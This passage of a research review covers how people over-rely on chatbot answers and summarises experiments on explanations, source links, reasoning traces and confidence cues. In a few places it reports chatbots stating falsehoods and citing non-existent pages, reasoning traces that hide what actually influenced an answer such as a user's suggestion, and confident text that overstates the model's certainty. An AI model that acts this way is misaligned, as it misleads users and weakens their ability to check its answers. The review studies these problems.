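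In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible rather than the passenger, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*).

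The passenger could have found the mistake by reading another page of the same site, about as easily as the lawyers could have looked up *Varghese*. But he was a customer asking a company about its own policy, while Schwartz and LoDuca were professionals vouching for the law to a judge. In both cases, responsibility fell on those who presented the chatbot's statement to someone else as reliable.

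## Explanations and source links: an experiment with 308 people

Schwartz had to look outside ChatGPT to find out whether *Varghese* was a real case. Chatbots now often give reasons and source links with an answer so that users can judge it on the spot. Well before chatbots, researchers hoped explanations would help people judge a system's predictions in a similar way. For example, a loan officer who could see a system's reasons for predicting a default could notice when they were bad and overrule the prediction.

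### Explanations before chatbots

Early experiments seemed to support this, since people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. In one of them, people working alone correctly classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake 51% of the time. With the AI's help they reached 75%, but the AI alone reached 87%. Anything that made people agree with such a system would raise their scores, even if it didn't improve their judgement.

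Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to decide whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the test questions it was a short written argument.

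The explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words it based that answer on. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, which raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, so participants may have noticed its mistakes and learned to rely on it less. For the test questions, by contrast, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same concise style. Participants therefore saw wrong answers backed by competent arguments, as a fluent chatbot's wrong answers tend to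 be.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that the earlier explanations failed because they saved people too little work. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Reading an argument about a test question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so many people do neither and accept what the AI says.

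To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct, and the AI's accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), but it reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50), which are hard to solve unaided. The same route written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because following the list is tedious. Raising the bonus for each correct large maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept fewer wrong answers.

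These results support the account, though it did not predict how hard a task has to be before an explanation helps. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected explanations to help in the medium mazes too. In a further test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong, but a system that could mark its own mistakes would hardly need a person to check for them.

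*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A route through a maze does this, and so does a passage from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted words in a film review do not, because a reviewer can praise the special effects and still hate the film. An explanation may also be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. If the AI's route crosses a wall, its reasoning failed, but another route may still lead to the same exit.

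Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, no such gain could clearly be credited to the explanations. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, and it is easier to judge an explanation verifiable when it is known to have worked. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed how hard it was to check the AI's answer and measured the effect.

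Both arguments suggest that a chatbot's explanation will do little to help users notice a mistake, because they have to look up the facts in the explanation to check it. A source link should help more, provided that users follow it.

### Watching 16 people use ChatGPT

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with every square.

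ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in the remaining case it gave no answer. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.2 out of 7 on average) as when they accepted a right one (6.0).

The researchers then had participants try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or telling it that it was wrong. Participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is no better evidence than the assurance Schwartz got about *Varghese*.

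Sources were more useful. Across both rounds, participants who checked sources rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer in seven cases and accepted it in four. On the rice question, one of them learned from a source that ChatGPT had the board size wrong. Participants also became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, for example by saying both that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted twice. With so few people, these counts could only suggest what to test next.

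### One question, eight kinds of response

In the main experiment, in August 2024, Kim and colleagues had 308 American adults each answer eight two-option questions. Each question came with a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations, matched to the questions at random.

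One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The correct answer is no.

| Display | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes |
| Explanation only | No, because Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48% | Yes, because Brazil is the largest country and has over 213 million of the continent's 430 million people |
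| Sources only | No, with links to three pages about population | Yes, with links to three pages about population |
| Both | The explanation for "no", then the links | The explanation for "yes", then the links |

The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify both the right answer and the wrong one. The explanations therefore argue for an answer and are not reasoning traces. The links came from Perplexity, which received the same prompts. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere and did not tell them during the experiment whether they or Theta had been right.

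| Display | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

There were only two options, so anyone who answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong had chosen the same answer as Theta. The rate of this over-reliance was 78.2% with neither feature, 82.8% with only an explanation, 68.2% with only sources and 76.9% with both.

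Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as they had in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The rise for wrong answers was less than five points and on its own could be chance, but it fits the earlier findings. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses had an explanation but no links, right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and wrong answers 5.51, so participants could not tell which answers to reject by how well justified they seemed.

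Showing sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When people saw an explanation as well as sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither, and were considerably more confident in the result. After a wrong answer, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question when they had seen neither feature, 47% when they had seen sources and 26% when they had seen both.

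Blanchard and colleagues interpret this contrast in a way that broadly fits the maze studies. In their view, links reduce the effort of checking, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Even with the best display, sources alone, people distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers, accepting 73% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

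### Most people never opened a link

If links work by making checking easier, the benefit should come from people who open them. Participants opened at least one link for 22% to 28% of the responses that had any, depending on the display, and did so no more often when Theta was wrong than when it was right. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time they could. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split between habitual checkers and non-checkers.

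These rates are not unusually low. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people clicked on references about 12% of the time with ChatGPT, the highest rate of the systems tested. Checking sources was far more common (64%) among the 16 people Kim and colleagues watched, but a researcher was listening to them and, in the second round, they had a list of prompts that included asking for sources.

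Opening a link roughly doubled the time people spent on a question, from 1.1 minutes to 2.1. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The researchers got those links by asking a search tool to justify the wrong answer, so some of the pages may not have settled the question.

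When Theta was wrong, people who ignored the links still did slightly better than people who had no links, who were right only 19.5% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence* that the benefit of sources may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from what people read there. Credibility could explain why people accepted more of the right answers, but not why they accepted fewer of the wrong ones, since a credible site should make those more convincing too.

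The web addresses themselves may have helped, because Theta displayed them in full. One question asked whether our eyes have more than a million moving parts, and the answer counted as correct was yes. One address under the wrong answer contained the words "over 2 million working parts", so participants could see the conflict without opening the link. But the difference between people who ignored the links and people who had none is small, and those who ignored them were not a random group.

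Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. To make evidence easier to reach, they put two evidence documents behind buttons in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named this evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation, which matches the slight drop in clicks that Kim and colleagues saw when there was an explanation. However, the task asked people to judge the AI, so it probably encouraged more checking than everyday use does.

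### Explanations that contradict themselves

The explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil contradicts itself, because 213 million is only about half of 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, including this one, had such a contradiction. According to another, skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the figures it gave were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third included both the claim that the platypus is the only mammal that does not bear live young and the fact that echidnas lay eggs.

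When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% if it did not. Some participants explained the problem in their comments, and one worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50%.

A contradiction can therefore warn people about an answer without an outside source, but about 70% missed or disregarded it and accepted the wrong answer. People who saw contradictions did only slightly better than those who saw no explanation, who were right 26.8% of the time, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the harm that a convincing explanation does.

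Even this comparison is weak, because the researchers found the contradictions in what ChatGPT had written rather than planting them. They were therefore comparing three questions with nine others, and people may have found the three easier for unrelated reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for users. That seems sensible, but it would not help with the nine of the 12 wrong answers that had consistent explanations.

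### The best display depends on how often the AI is right

Sources alone gave the best results when Theta was wrong, and explanations and sources together gave the best results when it was right. A designer who has to choose one display for every answer cannot know which answers will be wrong, so the choice depends on how often the system is wrong.

If the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases, a person's overall accuracy is:

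accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Showing both features was better than showing neither or only an explanation, whether Theta was right or wrong, so those two options drop out. That leaves:

- sources only: 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*)
- both: 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*)

Adding an explanation to the sources raises accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when the AI is wrong. If *p* is the proportion of answers the AI gets right, these effects cancel out when 6.5*p* = 8.7(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 8.7 ÷ 15.2, or about 57%. Adding the explanation therefore improves overall accuracy only when the AI is right more often than that.

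| AI is right | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 50% |
| 75% of the time | 55.9% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 75% |
| 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 90% |

All of this assumes, probably wrongly, that people would accept the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones however reliable the AI was. The participants got no feedback, so they could not learn how reliable Theta was. People who regularly used a system that was right 90% of the time would presumably reject fewer of its right answers than these participants did, and would probably miss more of its errors too.

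The 57% break-even point is also imprecise. Each of the two gaps used to calculate it has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of roughly 3.5 points. If one gap were underestimated by that much and the other overestimated by that much, the true break-even point would be about 34% or 80%, depending on which gap was underestimated.

The last column of the table is another reason not to treat 57% as a design rule. Once the AI is right more than about 55% of the time, people would do better to accept all its answers than to use any of these displays as the participants did. The explanation improves the score at high accuracy mainly by making people agree with the AI more, which is the effect Bansal and colleagues found in the early experiments. Fok and Weld, like Shaw and Nave, accept that deferring to a more accurate adviser can be right, so some of what counts here as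 over-reliance may be a sensible policy that happened to lead to a wrong answer.

Accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm, as it might when the answer is a dose of medicine, the loss from adding an explanation counts five times and the break-even point rises to 43.5 ÷ 50, or 87%. Sources alone would then be the better display for any system less reliable than that.

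### Hard trivia and good links

Kim and colleagues wrote 32 questions based on two children's books of surprising facts, tested them on 50 people who had no help, and kept for the experiment the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. They wanted questions that people would need help with, but this method also selected questions on which the wrong answer sounds more plausible. When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, participants accepted 78% of its wrong answers and only 67% of its right ones. On ordinary questions, people would presumably catch more mistakes without explanations or sources.

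The answer key is also open to dispute. For the question about moving parts in the eye, ChatGPT's explanation of the supposedly correct answer includes the caveat that each component "may not be a moving part per se". A participant who checked carefully and answered no would count as wrongly rejecting a correct answer.

A chatbot that is wrong half the time is also much worse than the systems people use now, and chatbots rarely give bare one-line answers outside experiments. Every participant saw both bare and fuller answers, so the bare ones may have looked suspicious by comparison, which could have exaggerated how much explanations increase agreement. In their comments, 28 people said they had rejected Theta's answer when it gave no explanation. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) adds that much of the research on sources uses general-knowledge questions, whereas people often ask chatbots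 about their own circumstances, and there may be no single page that answers those questions.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) provides some support for the finding about sources, using a different task. In its two online experiments, a chatbot made claims about a dataset and cited the analysis steps behind each one. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate to participants and incorrect claims seem less accurate. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not whether people would act on them.

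Theta's links were also more reliable than users can generally expect. Kim and colleagues found that all of them led to real pages on the right subject, and that the pages tended to be accurate. Chatbots often cite pages that do not support their claims, and some have cited pages that do not exist. Most participants never opened a link, so most would not have noticed if Theta had done the same.

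## Showing the model's reasoning, or the case for and against its answer

ChatGPT wrote Theta's explanations to defend answers that the researchers had already chosen. A reasoning trace, by contrast, is the text a model generates before its answer, as it works through the problem. It therefore looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, and a reader might hope to find any mistake in it.

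Most users of commercial chatbots see only a summary of the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting reveals the original. With newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, developers receive the summary only if they request it. In the Claude app, users of Claude 4 models could expand a "Thinking" section to read the summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar practice for the older models o3 and o4-mini. Some models that anyone can download provide the full trace. DeepSeek R1 does, and so does OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

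Anthropic used to show the raw text of Claude's reasoning. When it introduced the feature in 2025, it argued that seeing how Claude thinks made the answers easier to understand and check. It now summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse. Experiments can test whether reading a model's reasoning helps people check its answers.

### Why a trace may not show how the model got its answer

A language model computes each new word from all the text before it, including its own reasoning trace, so the trace can change the answer and often improves it. But the trace leaves out the computation behind each word, so something can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. Suppose a student adds to a physics question that she thinks the answer is C. The model may favour C because she suggested it, yet write half a page of mechanics that arrives at C and never mentions her suggestion.

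*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects the model's computation, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do what they want. An explanation can have any of these without the others. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research in which correct reasoning traces and correct answers were only loosely correlated, and in which models gave right answers after intermediate text that was meaningless to readers. A summary of a trace can introduce further errors, for instance by omitting the step where the reasoning went wrong.

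The faithfulness of a trace matters less than one might expect to someone checking an answer. If the trace contains a valid proof, the answer is right however the model found it. Even a perfectly faithful trace won't help a reader who can't judge the proof. Fok and Weld's argument about explanations also applies to traces, which should help only people who can use them to verify the answer.

### Exam problems that people could follow but not solve

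Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who have no other way to check an answer. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and recruited high-school graduates, who would understand the subjects but struggle to solve the problems. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems were correct; four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

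The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a short summary of the trace, much like those in commercial chatbots
- the answer with an argument that it was right, which another model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, which that other model also wrote afterwards

Their main measure was "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those a person judged right. Over-reliance is the share of the wrong answers that she judged right. If four of eight answers are wrong and she accepts six, including two of the wrong ones, her false trust is two out of six, or 33%, and her over-reliance is two out of four, or 50%. False trust also depends on the AI's accuracy. Someone who accepts every answer has an over-reliance of 100% with any system, but her false trust is 50% if the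 AI is wrong half the time and 10% if it is wrong one time in ten.

| Display | Answers judged right | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with giving no explanation, but in their own figures, false trust was highest when people saw the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That may well be true, but it means the explanations helped.

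### How many wrong answers people accepted

The first table also gives the rate of over-reliance, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of all answers as correct, and 47.3% of those were wrong, so the wrong answers they accepted made up 27.1% of all answers. Half of all answers were wrong, so people accepted 27.1 ÷ 50, or 54.2%, of the wrong ones. The same calculation for the other displays gives the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report separately.

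| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

(The accuracy figures differ by up to 1.3 points from what the acceptance rates imply, perhaps because the researchers left a few people out of one calculation.)

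People who saw the full trace accepted almost the same number of wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. They accepted many more right answers, which is why their false trust was lower. Only people who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers. Seeing arguments for and against the answer helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The summary also did both, by smaller margins, although Palod and colleagues describe the arguments for and against as the only display that did.

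People judged answers equally accurately with the full trace and the two-sided arguments because the AI was right exactly half the time. If they kept accepting right and wrong answers at these rates but the AI was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments make more sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

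The study may be too small to support any of these comparisons. Palod and colleagues call the supposed increase in false trust significant but report no test for it. Participants made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per display, so a difference between two displays has a standard error of about 7 points. Chance could therefore easily explain both the 7-point advantage of arguments for and against over the answer alone and the 6-point difference in false trust. Reliably detecting a real effect of that size would take roughly 180 people per display.

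The increases in accepted right answers, about 15 points with the trace and 14 with the one-sided argument, are significant at the usual threshold (p ≈ .03 and .04). They would not be significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and these calculations overstate significance because they treat each person's answers as independent.

The arguments against an answer may also have contained little information. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, DeepSeek R1 had correctly solved an integral. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a missing factor of a half, but DeepSeek R1 had made none of them. One could raise such objections to almost any integral. They may prompt a reader to look again, but they don't help her decide whether this answer is wrong.

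Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the traces. Yet the traces were the only texts that DeepSeek R1 generated while reaching its answers. A different model wrote the arguments without access to that process. The ratings therefore measured the texts' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to that process.

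When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer as correct 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. A clear trace may have persuaded people too easily. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so those who had already accepted the answer may have rated the reasoning more favourably.

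### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

The exam participants had less knowledge than the AI, but in many jobs the person using the AI has information it lacks, such as how a candidate came across in an interview. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided which job candidates to hire. A formula determined the correct decisions from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, with personality fit counting most. Participants saw ten past decisions so that they could work out the pattern.

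In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI saw the personality rating. In the next 20, only the participants saw it, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. In every round, participants made a decision, saw the recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision. Some participants saw no reasoning, some saw a brief version, and some saw a longer one. Both versions were based on the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

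| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, first 20 rounds | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| The same, once people had the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People sensibly followed the AI less once they knew more than it did, but those who saw its reasoning still agreed with more of its recommendations. Agreement was about 81.5% with the reasoning shown and 77.3% without it, a statistically significant difference (p < .001) but less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions.

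Suppose a job candidate has excellent education and experience but got the lowest personality rating in her interview. An AI with no information about the interview recommends hiring her, and its reasoning from the information it has can be faultless. The manager who reads that reasoning has to remember that the most important factor is missing and weigh it against a finished argument. If the manager gives the argument too much weight, her own knowledge has less influence on the decision, which is what Chen and colleagues mean by crowding out. Checking the reasoning for mistakes would not help, because the problem is the missing interview information.

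This account fits the results, but the experiment did not measure how people weighed the information. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect as longer reasoning, so people were probably not just impressed by length. Having to decide first did not prevent the effect, which is more evidence that this precaution is weak.

The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret than the agreement. Chen and colleagues calculate the gain by subtracting accuracy in the first 20 rounds from accuracy in the next 20. The AI was better than unaided people in the first 20 rounds, so following it more closely raised accuracy a little. That higher starting point explains part of why the gain was 2 to 3 points smaller. Only the rest would reflect knowledge that people had and did not use, so the full difference overstates what they lost.

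### Finding errors in the reasoning itself

A reader can also look for a flaw in the reasoning instead of judging the answer itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with moral judgements in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of 800 people saw one picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning steps behind that verdict. In some cases, the researchers removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

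| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, and they were also the most common when Park and colleagues examined explanations from six models. The figure may be low partly because the question asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". A reader could notice a gap, think the step too obvious to write out, and reasonably answer no.

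People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who reported the error gave much lower ratings. Noticing a flaw may have reduced their trust, or people who disliked the verdict may have searched harder for flaws. The experiment can't separate these explanations because researchers can't randomly assign people to notice an error.

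The researchers also varied the tone. People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral, and 40.5% when it was confident. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, since the average across the three kinds of planted error would be about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report an error whether or not there was one, and the averages don't show how much it weakened their ability to find real errors.

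In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, a small experiment by Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), the layout of a model's reasoning affected how often people found errors in it. Fifty people recruited in university classes were given GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, logic or factual questions, in six layouts. They found the step with the planted error 95.5% of the time when the reasoning was a plain sequence of steps, but only 57.1% of the time when it began with a plan and then carried it out. Slightly more people nevertheless preferred the layout with the plan (26% against 22%).

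With the plan, participants also flagged sound reasoning as wrong more often (19.2% against 7.7%), but those rates probably represent about five and two people out of 26, so the difference could be chance. The gap in finding errors is too large to be chance, but it may be partly due to the wording and length of the texts, which differed along with the layout. Participants also saw the same problem in all six layouts, some with errors and some without, so they could have spotted a mistake by comparing them, which ordinary users cannot do.

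The type of task probably explains most of the difference between the two experiments. A reader can be certain that a multiplication step is wrong by redoing it, but she has no such test for whether a moral argument lacks a premise. The steps in the exam answers did have definite right answers, but most participants couldn't work them out, so they had trouble checking the steps too.

### When the evidence is in the same window

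In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, all participants could check each AI verdict against the two documents behind it, which were in the same window. Each participant assessed eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and was wrong on half of the claims. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither.

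| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. Their participants were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than participants in the other experiments were. They used about 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, while people using Theta's best display accepted 73% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones.

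Several features of the design could account for that. Participants could open each claim's two documents with one click, and 64% opened both for every claim. Instead of using the AI's verdict, they could choose to "do more research", which commits a person to less than declaring the AI wrong and so makes the verdict easier to reject. The explanations quoted the documents and described how they bore on the verdict, so a reader could compare the two. But every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much that access contributed to the good performance.

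The studies also disagree less about one-sided explanations than their conclusions suggest. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the use of wrong verdicts was 4 points higher when the verdict was explained. The corresponding increase was 3.8 points for the one-sided argument on the exam problems and 4.6 points for Theta's explanations. None of these increases is distinguishable from chance on its own. With about 70 people per group, Warren and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, so their result doesn't show that access to evidence removes the effect.

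The results are clearer on how people used the evidence. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw an explanation. Many seem to have accepted the quoted passages in place of the originals. This saved them time and did no detectable harm in this study, where the documents were short and the researchers had checked the explanations. Warren and colleagues warn that explanations could also contain selective or out-of-context quotes, and a reader who doesn't open the document would have no way to notice.

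## Confidence wording, highlighted text and warnings

Few people have time to open the sources behind every answer, so they need a way to decide which answers to check. A system can help by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. It might write "I'm not sure, but...", state its confidence as a percentage, highlight its least certain words or display a permanent notice that it can make mistakes.

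### Where the signals come from

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they compute a probability for every possible next token. Software can use these probabilities to highlight the unlikely tokens in a model's output. In an experiment described below, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) highlighted tokens with a probability below about 37% in red and other tokens below about 61% in pink.

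These probabilities reflect the choice of words as well as the facts. A model may split the probability between "drowsiness" and "sleepiness" when describing a drug's side effect, and the software would then highlight whichever word appeared, even though both mean the same thing. The model may also give a high probability to a false date, which would appear without highlighting.

Developers can also estimate confidence in a whole answer. They can ask the model how sure it is and show the reply as a number or a sentence, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that current methods often produce overconfident estimates, even for wrong answers. A standing notice displays the same words under every answer and involves no estimate.

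People can use a signal to decide which answers to doubt only if it usually differs between right and wrong answers. The reader who was 80% sure of every summary was well calibrated, but that confidence couldn't help anyone pick out the wrong summaries. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) conjectures that filtering out low-confidence answers works poorly in practice because confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, so the filter also removes many right answers.

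### What the model's confidence indicates and what readers infer

A model may have a useful internal signal about whether its answer is right that its text does not convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap by having 301 people read models' answers with explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

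The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped judgements by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. If people were 90% sure of the answers in a group and only 60% were right, the gap for that group is 0.30. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size, and a lower error means better calibration.

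| Calibration error | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

The measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

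| Discrimination | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the text may sound more confident than the model's internal confidence justifies because developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. They also suggest that a model that has already stated an answer may tend to continue with text that supports it.

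In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths and began by stating that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination between the two was 0.54 with the long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 0.57 when the model only gave its answer and said how sure it was.

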